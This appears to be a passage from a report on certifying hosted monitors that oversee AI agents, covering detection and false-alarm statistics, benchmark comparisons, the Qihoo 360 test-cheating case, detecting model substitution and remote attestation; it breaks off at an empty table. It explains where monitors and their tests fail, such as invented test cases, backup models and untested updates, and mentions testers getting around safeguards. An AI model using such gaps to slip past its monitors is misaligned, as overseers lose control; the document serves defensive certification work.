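A detection rate without a false alarm rate can therefore mislead buyers, and so can a single score that combines detection and false alarms. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a paper about a filter of that name, compares the filter with general-purpose models such as DeepSeek. The filter and DeepSeek had almost the same F1 score for harmful requests, at 88.8% and 88.5%. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are real. The testers then set each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless requests. At that setting, the filter caught 78.6% of harmful requests and DeepSeek caught 46.6%.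 Reasoning models tend to give scores close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold enough to remove false alarms also makes them miss many harmful requests. The ranking should be treated with caution because it favours the paper's own filter, but the example still shows that models with similar F1 scores can differ widely in detection when false alarms are limited. For the invented monitor, even a 5% limit would allow 500,000 false alarms a day.

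Rarity makes the false alarm rate easier to measure. A random sample of 10,000 real actions would usually contain no harmful ones, so the certifier can send ordinary traffic to the monitor and count the alerts as false alarms. The sampling assumption holds in this case. Tuzhykov advises platforms to measure false alarms on their own traffic.

The same method doesn't work for detection. To collect 299 harmful actions by random sampling, the certifier would have to examine about 30 million actions, which is the monitor's entire workload for three days. Someone would also have to judge each action correctly. So testers write their own harmful cases or have a model write them.

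### What comparisons by outsiders have found

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It succeeds BELLS, a benchmark from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, and none of the three researchers works for a filter vendor. They tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including dedicated filters and general-purpose models asked whether a text was harmful. The main test of requests had 1,100 harmful prompts, 100 for each of 11 kinds of harm, and 300 harmless ones. The researchers wrote some prompts by hand, took others from existing collections and generated the rest, then ran the test five times.

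Tuzhykov examined one hosted service, Tuteliq Detect, which looks for fraud and abuse in messages on platforms with young users. The study used 1,179 harmful and 1,153 harmless cases in English, Ukrainian and mixtures of languages. Language models wrote all of them. A software company, ImproveIT Solutions, commissioned and paid for the work.

The table gives Tuzhykov's results for English text and Waibl and colleagues' results for requests, with 95% intervals in brackets. The two studies used different cases, so the Tuteliq figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

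| System | Source | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, a downloadable filter | Waibl and colleagues | 94.9% (93.4–96.1) | 0.0% (0.0–1.3) |
| Lakera Guard, a hosted filter | Waibl and colleagues | 89.6% (87.7–91.3) | 20.3% (16.2–25.2) |
| GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model | Waibl and colleagues | 89.5% (87.6–91.2) | 0.3% (0.1–1.9) |
| OpenAI's free filter | Waibl and colleagues | 74.1% (71.4–76.6) | 2.3% (1.1–4.7) |
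| Tuteliq Detect, a hosted filter | Tuzhykov | 88.6% (86.1–90.7) | 1.3% (0.7–2.4) |

The detection rates differ by far more than chance would explain. A customer who chose between OpenAI's filter and Qwen3Guard on price alone could end up with a detection rate 20 percentage points lower on requests like these.

The test used too few harmless prompts to show that a false alarm rate is very low. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300, but the upper end of the interval is still 1.3%, which would mean 130,000 false alarms a day for a service that makes 10 million daily checks. The formula for cases without a miss gives an upper limit of just under 1% for the same result, because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side. Both limits are far above one in 105,000. To support a rate that low, a tester would need about 315,000 harmless cases without a false alarm.

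Lakera Guard caught 95.3% of the harmful prompts in a test of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. This was the highest score of the 19 systems tested, but Lakera Guard also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts, which were innocent requests written in the style of an attack. Waibl and colleagues counted these as harmless because they were testing for harmful intent. Lakera could reply that its product is meant to recognise the style itself, in which case many of those flags were correct. Both definitions are defensible, so a certificate has to state which one the certifier used.

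The choice of harmless cases matters just as much for ordinary filters. Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline prompts, and the downloadable filter WildGuard raised false alarms on 0.3% of the harmless prompts that remained. *Safety-Flag* (2026) averages results over several public benchmarks and reports a false alarm rate of 13.1% for WildGuard. The filter's detection rates in the two studies are close, at 92.5% and 89.1%. The most likely explanation is that the harmless cases in *Safety-Flag* were harder.

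Test results also depend on how the tester instructs the model and scores its answers. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial", and its detection rate falls from 94.9% to 82.3% if the tester doesn't count that label as a detection. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 74.5% of prompts correctly with a one-line instruction and 84.5% with a longer one. One small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, gave a usable verdict on only about 1,120 of the 1,400 prompts, and its detection rate of 61.9% excludes the rest. A certifier of a live service should score a missing verdict by what happens next, so it counts as a miss if the agent's action goes ahead.

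These comparisons also become outdated quickly. According to CeSIA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, general-purpose models consistently beat dedicated filters in the earlier BELLS tests, which ran in January and February 2025. In BELLS-O, the best dedicated filters matched the best general-purpose models on ordinary harmful requests and answered about five times faster.

Waibl and colleagues didn't test agents, multi-turn conversations or real customer traffic, and Tuzhykov tested only messages. Buyers of monitors that judge what an agent is about to do still depend largely on vendors' own figures, such as those Apollo Research publishes for Watcher.

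### Why test cases differ from real ones

Invented test cases can cover only the kinds of harm their writers have thought of. Even for familiar kinds, the cases carry traces of the person or model that wrote them. In an early run of BELLS-O, a small model from Mistral scored 97%, well ahead of every other system. Waibl and colleagues became suspicious because a Mistral-based model had written part of the test. After another model rephrased those cases, the score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

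Tuzhykov found a larger gap. Tuteliq Detect caught 93.6% of the harmful cases that Claude wrote and 89.5% of those that Gemini wrote. Those two models wrote nearly all of the test. In a small control set written by a third model, Qwen, it caught only 19 of 28 harmful cases, or 67.9%. With so few cases, the interval runs from 49% to 82%, but even its upper end is below the rate for Claude's cases. A certifier that used a single model to write its cases might miss this gap.

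People trying to get past a monitor also adapt to it, which a fixed list of test cases can't do. *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement from December 2025, summarises tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Its testers found some way around the safeguards of every AI system they examined. Finding a general way around the safety rules took them minutes for one generation of systems and several hours for the next. A certifier could report a similar measure for a monitor, such as how many hours skilled testers worked before they first got past it. This would be a better guide than a percentage to how the monitor would perform against a determined attacker, though the result depends heavily on who the testers were.

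The monitored agents also change. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening.

Public test sets lose value once developers train on them. A filter trained on the questions may reproduce the answers without being any better at judging new cases. *Safety-Flag* marks the results where a filter's training data included the benchmark used to test it. Tuzhykov published the full test set, so others can check the work, but future filters may be trained on it. CeSIA's partners in BELLS-O restrict access to theirs. The risk that filters have been trained on the test cases gives a certifier another reason to write new ones for each assessment.

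Finally, a service's detection rate can vary between customers because they receive different mixes of messages. In Tuzhykov's test, the filter caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but only 63.6% of third-party reports of harm. Most of the harmful messages were from perpetrators, so the combined rate was 91%. On a platform where harmful messages were split evenly between the two types, the same filter would catch about 79%. Tuzhykov sent the third-party reports without the vendor's optional settings for them, so the gap may be smaller for customers who use those settings.

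The detection rate of OpenAI's filter varies even more between kinds of harm. Waibl and colleagues found that it caught 95% of requests about physical harm, 46% of those about privacy and 38% of those about scams and other manipulation. OpenAI may not have intended the filter to catch some of these, and CeSIA encourages vendors to state what their products are for.

A customer's rules can also be narrower than a benchmark's. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) describes models that find most threats under a benchmark's general labels but miss cases under one specific definition. Some models also block harmless requests because they rely on a broad idea of what is unsafe. A bank that forbids transfers to new accounts might see both kinds of error, since such a transfer looks normal elsewhere.

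### Why more testing has limits

Engineers faced a harder version of this problem long before language models, when regulators required that some aircraft systems have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked how anyone could know that software met such a requirement.

They considered a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing. An observer with no earlier opinion about its reliability should put the chance that it survives a further time t at:

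> t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance is one half, so a thousand hours without failure give only even odds of another thousand. For even odds of a billion more, the testers would first need a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. The same reasoning applies roughly to cases instead of hours. If the invented monitor caught 3,000 realistic harmful actions in a row, it would have about even odds of catching all of the next 3,000, which is a month's worth at 100 a day.

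An observer can start with more confidence if, for example, the vendor's earlier products worked well, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a good record adds less than one might hope. After n successes in n attempts, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten good releases, the chance that the next is also good would be 11 in 12, assuming it is similar to the others.

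Using two different monitors doesn't remove the limit either. If each missed 5% of harmful actions independently, both would miss only 0.25% of them. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so programs from separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose one harmful action in 20 is hard to detect, and each monitor misses 80% of the hard ones and 1% of the rest. Each still misses about 5% overall, but 3.2% now get past both, about 13 times as many as if all misses were independent.

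A certifier can still test a claim of 95% detection with a few hundred cases. The limits of testing matter when a customer relies on the monitor to prevent something very harmful. If a company's agents try to delete an important database 1,000 times a year, and the company can accept at most one missed attempt in ten years, the monitor must miss no more than one in 10,000. To show this, the certifier would need about 30,000 realistic, independent attempts without a miss. Littlewood and Strigini report that guidelines for the British nuclear industry never allowed anyone to assume a failure rate lower than one in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Plants that needed higher reliability had to add separate safety mechanisms. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that a later international standard, IEC 61508, also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability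 by testing.

A language model could cheaply write 30,000 attempted deletions, but the test would still be limited by how accurately the cases were labelled. Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, considers a similar development. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, but other doubts then became more important, including whether testers could trust their means of deciding which answers were right. Tests of monitors reach this limit early. In Tuzhykov's final test set, a language model disagreed with the label on 76 of the 2,332 cases. If even a tenth of those 76 labels are wrong, about 0.3% of all the labels are wrong, and a test with that error rate couldn't confirm a miss rate of 0.1% however many cases it had.

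### What a claim about detection should say

Certifiers should test detection, even though an exact rate on invented cases may give customers more confidence than it deserves. A modest test can expose a bad product. If a monitor catches 40% of harmful actions, the chance that it catches 40 or more out of 50 typical cases is less than one in ten million. A rate for a single kind of harm can also be useful. A company that mainly fears leaks of customer data can use a rate for leaks, even if nobody knows how the monitor would do on a kind of attack that doesn't exist yet.

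Littlewood and Strigini's later article supports this approach. They deny that one numerical limit applies to all software, a view some readers had attributed to them. Testers can show that a claim holds with some level of confidence, and both the claim and the confidence depend on the system and the evidence. They also warn against abandoning measurement for schemes that only check compliance, because such schemes give people little reason to learn whether their methods work.

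A certifier that caught 380 of 400 with the invented monitor might write:

> Between 1 and 31 March, we tested version 4.2 of the monitor at a threshold of 0.7, with blocking turned on. It blocked 380 of 400 attempts by English-language customer support agents to send customer data to an unapproved address (95.0%; 95% confidence interval 92.4% to 96.7%). We wrote these cases from 400 separate scenarios, which the vendor had not seen. They are not a sample of real incidents, so the interval covers only chance variation among cases like these. The monitor also blocked 100 of 10,000 harmless actions sampled from customers' traffic (1.0%; 95% confidence interval 0.8% to 1.2%). At 10 million harmless actions a day, this would mean about 80,000 to 120,000 false alarms a day. We did not test other kinds of harm, other languages, or people who had studied the monitor to get past it.

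The certifier should choose the threats, or at least publish a standard list, because a vendor would pick the ones its monitor handles best. For a short claim on a sales page, the vendor could accurately write "blocked 380 of 400 test attempts to leak customer data", as long as the false alarm rate appears beside it, but not "blocks 95% of threats".

A customer could reasonably use this result to choose between two monitors that faced the same cases. But it would be a poor reason to stop requiring human approval for large data exports, because the 20 missed attempts were all of a kind the certifier already knew how to write.

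## Is the service that was tested the one customers receive?

A certifier who reports that version 4.2 of the hypothetical monitor blocked 380 of 400 attempts usually has only the vendor's word that the test ran on version 4.2. Customers must also assume that their agents' requests go to the same version with the same settings. In 2015, companies that test antivirus software found that this assumption can be wrong even for software that runs on the customer's own computer.

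### The Qihoo 360 case

On 30 April 2015, the testing labs AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin revoked every certification and ranking they had given the Chinese company Qihoo 360 that year. Qihoo's antivirus product had four engines, the components that decide whether a file is malicious. According to the labs' joint statement, quoted in Graham Cluley's *Revealed*, every copy that Qihoo submitted had an engine from the Romanian company Bitdefender turned on by default and Qihoo's own engine, QVM, turned off. As far as the labs could determine, the copies available in Qihoo's main markets had QVM on by default and the Bitdefender engine off. Users could change this, but most users never change their settings, so labs normally test a product with its default settings.

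Qihoo also confirmed that it had directed the product's online lookups to servers closer to the labs. It acknowledged the different engine setup only after several requests.

Computerworld's *Antivirus test labs call Chinese security company cheat* reports that the labs had received the software from Qihoo itself because it was not widely available outside China. Downloading a copy might not have helped, since some versions on apparently public pages of Qihoo's websites had the same setup as the submitted ones. Routine testing did not reveal the difference. *Qihoo 360 says to quit test amid AV-C's cheating accusations* (He, 2015) reports that AV-Comparatives began investigating after an anonymous technology writer published an article about it in Chinese.

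Qihoo denied cheating. It said that it had declared the configuration when it submitted the product and that the labs had confirmed it. It said the outside engine was off in the public version because most users had less powerful computers, and that it turned the engine on for the tests "to satisfy lab conditions". Tom's Guide's *'Cheating' Chinese Antivirus Firm Blames Cultural Differences* reports that Qihoo added on Facebook that all Chinese vendors adapt their products for foreign labs, because those labs classify some add-ons that are popular and harmless in China as malware. Qihoo then withdrew from the three labs' tests, according to South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*.

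Some of this is reasonable. A lab in Austria may well misjudge what counts as harmful on a computer in Chengdu, and a slow computer may need a lighter engine. But even if Qihoo told the labs everything, people who read the rankings didn't know that the score belonged to a setup they would have to switch on themselves. Publishing a separate result for each setup would have solved this, and AV-TEST later did so. *Qihoo 360 Total Security (Default Engine)*, a results page from October 2017, shows that the product scored 1 out of 6 for protection with its default engine and received no certificate. The same version scored 4 with engines from Avira and Bitdefender, and received one. The gap was not always so large, since a Qihoo product listed with the QVM engine had scored 5.5 in December 2014.

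Within days, the labs also withdrew Tencent's rankings, for a different reason. CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating* (2015) reports that the labs found that all recent public versions of Tencent's products contained optimisations that did little for normal users and could even weaken their protection. Tencent's customers received the software the labs had tested, but the scores were still misleading. A certifier therefore needs to know both that the tested service matches the delivered one and that the test cases resemble real use.

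The labs could compare two copies of Qihoo's program and see which engine each was running. Outsiders can't do this with a hosted monitor. Its vendor may route requests differently by region, price plan or time of day, often for ordinary reasons such as switching to a backup model at busy times. A dishonest vendor could also give testers better service than customers, and outside testing alone can't rule that out.

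### Why testers cannot freeze a cloud service

The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an association of security vendors and testers, faced a version of this problem before the Qihoo case. Testers used to install each product in a sealed laboratory, run it against a fixed set of malicious files and repeat the test under the same conditions whenever someone disputed the result. By the late 2000s, many products looked up suspicious files in online databases that their makers constantly updated. AMTSO's *Best Practices for Testing in-the-Cloud Security Products* (2009) explains that testers can't freeze such products because they don't control the online part. If a tester repeats a disputed case a week later, the product may give a different answer, and nobody can recreate the original conditions to find out why.

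The order of testing also starts to matter. If a lab tests one product on Monday and another on Tuesday with the same files, the second vendor has an extra day to discover the files. Even within a single large scan, a slow product has more time to receive updates than a fast one.

AMTSO suggests either testing all products as close to the same time as possible or running many cases over a long period and comparing the products statistically. For the invented monitor, the certifier could send about 13 of its 400 cases on each day of March, instead of all 400 in one afternoon, so that the result describes the service over the whole month.

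AMTSO accepts that version numbers may change often or be unavailable during a long test, and lets testers report them only for the beginning or end, along with the dates. That compromise was sensible for antivirus databases but is weak for a monitor. A vendor that reports version 4.2 on both 1 March and 31 March could have run version 4.3 for two weeks in between. It would be better for the vendor to attach a version number to every verdict.

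The guidance also recommends that testers tell developers about a test where necessary, so that filters for unusual traffic don't distort the results. Otherwise, a monitor's vendor might block an account that suddenly sends hundreds of attempted data thefts. But a vendor that knows exactly when and from where the test will come is no longer treating the certifier as an ordinary customer. The certifier could instead tell the vendor that a test will take place within a three-month period, without identifying the account.

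### AMTSO's documents of September 2026

According to AMTSO's *Documents*, the organisation adopted two documents on language models on 2 September 2026. One extends its Sandbox Evaluation Framework. A sandbox is an isolated environment in which security software runs a suspicious program and records what it does. The June draft of the extension, *Sandbox Evaluation Framework* (Miller, Hund and colleagues, 2026), proposes rating how well a sandbox can do the same with a language model, by sending the model a set of prompts and recording its answers and attempted tool calls.

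The framework rates the sandbox and explicitly excludes the safety of the model inside it, so an oversight vendor could not use a good rating as evidence that its monitor detects harm. The framework's record-keeping rules would still suit a certifier. Miller and colleagues want sandboxes to send each prompt several times and to report the model's identifier and version, its sampling settings, the time of the run, and a hash of the system prompt. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and in practice it changes if even one character of the data changes. A certifier who recorded the hash of a monitor's instructions in March and again in June could tell whether the vendor had changed them, even if the vendor kept the text secret.

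The other document, *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (Corrons, Miller and colleagues, 2026), is new and closer to oversight services, since it covers products that protect AI agents, including gateways and cloud services. Its June draft recommends that testers first run each attack with the product switched off. If the attack fails anyway, for example because the agent's model refuses to carry it out, the security product should get no credit for stopping it. Ideally, testers repeat this check after the test, because somebody may have updated the agent's model in the meantime.

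Suppose that without the monitor, all 400 attempts succeed before the test but only 350 succeed after it. During the test, 20 attempts got through and 380 did not. If the agent itself refused 50 of those 380, the monitor stopped 330 of the 350 attempts that reached it, or 94.3%. That is close to the 95% it would have stopped if the agent had refused none. The larger problem is that the certifier can't tell how many of the 380 the monitor stopped without knowing when the agent's model changed. The tester should therefore keep records of each run and count the agent's refusals separately, as Corrons and colleagues advise.

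They also prefer evidence that testers can observe themselves over statements by the vendor. When testing an attempted theft of a customer list, the tester can use an email address it controls as the destination and check whether the list arrived. This shows what the service did with that request, but not which model made the decision.

### Can a tester tell which model is answering?

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* whether customers of a hosted language model can tell from its answers whether the provider is running the model it advertises. A provider might substitute a cheaper model to save money or when the advertised one is overloaded. The question applies to oversight vendors both as customers, because they buy models from such providers, and as providers, because they sell a hosted model of their own.

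Cai and colleagues express it as a statistical test. For a prompt x, a model can give many different answers y, each with some probability. P_spec is the set of probabilities for the advertised model, and P_actual is the set for whatever the provider really runs. The tester compares two hypotheses:

> H₀: P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every prompt x
>
> H₁: P_actual(y | x) ≠ P_spec(y | x) for some prompt x

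H₀ is the hypothesis that the provider is honest, and H₁ is the hypothesis that it has substituted another model. The tester collects answers from the service and from a trusted copy of the advertised model, then rejects H₀ if the two sets differ by more than chance would explain. If they don't differ that much, the tester has found no evidence of a substitution but hasn't shown that none took place.

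One way to measure the difference is to count matching tokens, the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time. Let A be the average number of positions at which two answers from the trusted copy have the same token, B the same average for two answers from the service, and C the average for one answer from each. The measure, called the squared maximum mean discrepancy, is:

> A + B − 2C

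If the models are the same, all three averages should be about equal and the result about zero. Suppose A and B are both 20 but C is only 17. The result is then 6, because answers resemble others from the same source more than those from the other source. To find out whether 6 is large, the tester mixes the two sets of answers, divides them at random and recalculates the result, repeating this 1,000 times in this case. If fewer than 5% of the random divisions give 6 or more, the tester rejects H₀.

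Cai and colleagues mainly tried to detect quantisation, which makes a model cheaper to run by storing its weights with less precision. On smaller models, the test's power (the chance that it detects a real substitution) was always below 0.2 and usually about 0.05, even when every answer came from the quantised version. A power of 0.05 is no better than chance, because the test wrongly flags an honest provider 5% of the time. The test worked better on larger models, but its power fell to about 0.05 when only 20% of the answers came from the quantised version.

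Training a classifier to recognise the compressed model's style did not work either. Each classifier learned from 10,000 answers per model version, then labelled new answers as coming from the original or the compressed model. Accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing. In earlier research, the same approach was about 98% accurate at telling different models apart and about 80% at telling large and small models of the same series apart. A tester therefore has a good chance of noticing that a provider has switched to another company's model, a fair chance of noticing a switch to a smaller model from the same series, and almost no chance of noticing compression from style alone.

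If customers get a compressed version of a monitor, a certifier should run its detection test on that version. Cai and colleagues report that one large model answered 78.2% of questions on a general knowledge test correctly in its original form and 77.8% after compression. A difference this small may not matter much to customers, but the study did not test monitors. A compressed monitor could have almost the same overall accuracy while missing more of one rare kind of harm.

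These tests can also cast suspicion on honest providers. When Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and sent 100 prompts to several services, none of the answers exactly matched those from their own copies of the models. Different hardware and software can slightly change the numbers a model computes, which leads to different words. A tester who finds a difference should ask the provider to explain it before alleging a substitution.

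The strongest software check compares the probabilities that the service assigns to each token with those from the tester's own copy of the model. But many providers reveal few or none of these probabilities, and a certifier testing a vendor's private monitor will rarely have either the probabilities or a copy of the model. It could instead save the monitor's scores from March and compare them with scores on similar new cases in June. Scores are much better than verdicts for detecting changes. If the average score for attempted data leaks falls from 0.93 to 0.81, the certifier can see that something has changed, even though the monitor still blocks nearly all of them at a threshold of 0.7. This would show a change since March, but not whether the certifier and the customers get the same service in June.

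### A signal agreed in advance

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a method that works better because the auditor prepares the models beforehand. Many hosted models show a short summary of their reasoning next to the answer. For each model, the auditor draws up a secret list of tokens and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those tokens slightly more often in its summaries. The provider switches on the add-on only for the summary, so the answer should stay the same.

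Later, the auditor counts the listed tokens in a summary and compares the count with what is normal for that model:

> Z = (number of listed tokens − usual number) ÷ usual variation

Suppose summaries of a certain length contain 45 listed tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A summary with 30 would have a Z of −3, which suggests that another model wrote it.

With the threshold set so that 1% of honest summaries raised a false alarm, the method caught an average of 99.9% of substitutions in mathematics, 97.5% in general problem solving and 100% in programming. The worst result for any pair of models was 87.4%. The method often detected compression too. It flagged at least 91% of summaries from versions stored at 8-bit precision for three of the four models, but between 4% and 45% for the smallest model, depending on the subject.

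The four models had only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the models behind commercial monitors. The method also needs the provider's cooperation, so it best suits a vendor that wants a certificate. Some monitors, such as AI Guard, return a reason with each verdict, which could contain the signal, but a monitor that returns only a score has no text to contain it. Translating the reasons for customers might weaken the signal, since rewriting the summaries bilingually reduced average detection to 79%.

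More importantly, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the signal shows which model wrote the summary, but not necessarily which model produced the answer. A vendor could have a fast model decide and the enrolled model explain the decision afterwards, perhaps just to save money. The certifier would find the right signal in every stated reason and still not know which model had chosen to ALLOW or DENY.

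### When 5% of requests go to a weaker model

Suppose the invented monitor has a backup model for busy periods. The main model catches 95% of harmful actions, the backup catches 60%, and 5% of all requests go to the backup. The overall detection rate is then:

> 0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% = 93.25%

If 100 harmful actions a day reach the monitor, it now misses 6.75 on average instead of 5, or about 640 more in a year. But in a test of 400 cases, the certifier should expect the monitor to catch 373 instead of 380. The 95% confidence interval for 373 out of 400 runs from 90.4% to 95.3%, so that result would be consistent with the advertised 95%. The certifier would need about 1,300 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a standard two-sided test at the 5% level.

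The problem would be much easier to find if each verdict were labelled with the model version that produced it, because the certifier could then score the backup's cases separately. About 20 of the 400 cases would go to the backup, which would catch about 12. The confidence interval for 12 out of 20 runs from 39% to 78%, far below 95% even with so few cases.

The test might also miss the backup entirely. If the vendor uses it mainly for customers on its cheapest plan, a certifier with an expensive account would correctly measure 95%, but those customers would be getting a different service. The certifier should therefore buy accounts on several plans and in several regions, and test at both busy and quiet hours.

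All of this still relies on labels the vendor writes. Remote attestation, in which the server's hardware signs a record of the software it has loaded, can make those labels much harder to get wrong.

### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that isolates running code from the rest of the machine. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a small, encrypted computer inside a computer. Even the company operating the server should not be able to read or change what happens inside.

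For the invented monitor, the process would have four steps:

1. **Measure the code.** When the protected area starts, the hardware calculates a hash of the software that it loads. That software then calculates a hash of the monitor's model weights.
2. **Sign the measurement.** The processor signs the hashes with a secret key that never leaves the chip. The signed statement also contains a new public key, which anyone can use to encrypt data for this protected area alone.
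3. **Compare it with a published value.** The customer's software checks the signature to confirm that it came from genuine hardware. It then compares the hashes with those published for version 4.2. It also needs to confirm that the statement is recent, since an old one could describe software that is no longer running.
4. **Release the data only on a match.** If everything matches, the customer's software encrypts the agent's session with the new public key and sends it. If the vendor has loaded a different version, the hashes don't match and the session stays with the customer.

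A certifier could publish the expected hashes in its certificate. An engineer might forget to update a version number such as "4.2" after a small repair, but the hash changes whenever the code does. If the vendor publishes its code and build instructions, outsiders can build the program themselves and check that they get the same hash. Otherwise the certifier can examine the code in private and publish only the hash.

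Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, applies this idea to a consumer service. It handles AI requests that need more computing power than the user's device has. Apple publishes its servers' software for outside researchers to inspect, and the device sends requests only to servers that can prove they run published software. Unlike oversight vendors, Apple designs the device, the server chips and the software, so it can make all three enforce the check. This also means that users have to trust Apple's hardware as well as its service. If an oversight vendor rented protected servers, its customers would have to trust a chip maker or cloud company instead.

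### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl and colleagues, at the University of Cambridge, designed a way to connect a test result to the model that later answers users. The auditor and the model's maker each send encrypted material to a protected area, so the maker never sees the test cases and the auditor never sees the weights. Software there runs the test and publishes a signed statement linking the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.

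When a user later sends a prompt, a protected area checks whether the loaded model has the same hash as the tested one and runs it only if so. The user receives the answer with a signed statement linking it to that model and its score. A customer of an oversight service could likewise receive each verdict with evidence that it came from the model that blocked 380 of 400 attempts. The design would also keep a certifier's test cases out of the vendor's logs, which testing through an ordinary customer account can't do.

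The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a trusted execution environment. To fit the model into the available memory, the researchers compressed its weights to 4 bits each. They sent it 500 prompts from each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations, and compared the enclave with three unprotected setups.

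| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Correct answers on the knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores, compressed model | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores, compressed model | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, compressed model | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, graphics processor (GPU), 16-bit model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost of running the model on an ordinary processor. Schnabl and colleagues report a cost 21.7 times as high as on a GPU, the chip companies normally use for language models. However, their own prices give that ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave, and a ratio of about 48 with one.

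At these speeds, the prototype could not support a live monitor, because a 20-token verdict would take about 11 seconds to write. A vendor charging one cent per check would earn $100,000 a day from 10 million checks. If each check used 1,000 tokens, running them in the enclave would cost about $580,000 a day, compared with about $12,000 on the GPU.

Most of that overhead comes from not using a GPU, and newer GPUs support trusted execution themselves. Cai and colleagues ran a small model on one such GPU, the Nvidia H100, with and without the protection. With 64 requests at a time, protection reduced the number of tokens processed per second by less than 3% but increased the delay before the first token by 16%, from 68 to 79 milliseconds. On those figures, attestation would be practical for the vendor if its monitor fits on one GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect a higher overhead in a production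 system, perhaps five times. They also noted in 2025 that the protected mode did not support spreading a model over several GPUs, which would exclude the largest monitors.

In Schnabl and colleagues' system, the maker can compress a model inside a protected area, which signs a statement that the small version came from the large one. The maker can then have the small version tested and offer users the large one. The signed statement doesn't prove that the two perform equally well, and in the prototype the compressed model scored 7.5 percentage points lower than the 16-bit one on the knowledge test. A certifier should therefore test the exact version customers will use.

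Security researchers have broken the protections of several kinds of trusted hardware, so customers need a way to stop trusting affected systems until the maker repairs them.

### Mathematical proof instead of trusted hardware

A provider can also prove with cryptography that a particular model produced a particular answer. It publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a kind of fingerprint that ties the provider to them without revealing them. After running the model, it produces a proof that those weights, applied to the customer's input, give the stated output. Anyone can check the proof without having to trust a chip maker. In a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns nothing else about the weights.

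The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to produce a proof. Schnabl and colleagues describe one such proof system as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach, and Cai and colleagues also consider the overhead substantial for large language models. If producing a proof took 1,000 times as long as running the monitor, a verdict that normally takes 100 milliseconds would take 100 seconds, which is longer than an agent could reasonably wait before every action.

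A certifier could ask for proofs of only a small random sample of past verdicts, chosen after they were issued. If 5% of verdicts came from the backup model, a sample of 100 would have about a 0.6% chance (0.95^100) of including none of them. The vendor would have to keep the inputs until the certifier chose the sample, which might conflict with a promise to delete them quickly. The proofs would also have to cover the monitor's exact score, because two models often agree on whether to ALLOW or DENY. At 100 seconds each, 100 proofs would take less than three hours of computing, so spot checks may become practical well before proofs of every verdict.

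### What attestation does not prove

Attestation can show that a particular program and model ran on genuine hardware, but not that they detect harm. A monitor that answered ALLOW to every request would still produce a valid attestation statement each time. The hash becomes useful to customers once a certifier has tested the program it identifies and published the result alongside the hash.

The measurement also covers only what the designers include. A vendor might load the monitor's threshold or the customer's rules from a database after the protected area has started. If an engineer then raised the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9, the monitor would flag fewer actions, but the hash of the program would stay the same. Schnabl and colleagues' design lets the protected software add data to the signed statement, and a monitor should add its threshold, its instructions and the customer's rules.

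Attestation leaves a larger gap when the monitor calls a model on another company's servers, as AI Guard and, by default, Watcher do. The vendor's attestation would cover the program that prepares the request and reads the answer, but not the model that makes the judgement. The model's provider would have to attest its own servers to close this gap. Until it does, the certifier can check the model only through contracts, audit reports and the statistical tests that Cai and colleagues found to be weak.

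Attestation also does not reveal requests that never reached the protected area, because the hardware has nothing to sign. To find them, customers have to compare the signed verdicts with their own records. Suppose a customer's email system sent 50,000 messages for its agents in March, and the customer holds matching signed verdicts for 48,500 of them. Even if every signature is valid, 1,500 messages went out without a check.

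## How long does a certificate stay true when the service keeps changing?

Signed verdicts can show customers which version of the monitor they received. But if the vendor updates the monitor weekly and the certifier tests it once a year, up to 51 of the year's 52 versions go untested, so customers will usually receive one the certifier never tested. Quarterly tests, which AIUC-1 requires, would still leave 48 untested.

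Most updates are probably harmless or improvements. But if each had a 1% chance of badly damaging detection, the chance that at least one of the 51 did so would be about 40%. Small losses also add up. If a monitor's detection rate fell by a tenth of a percentage point with each update, it would drop from 95% to about 90% in a year. A vendor that compared each version only with the previous one would probably never notice.

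| What changes | Example | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
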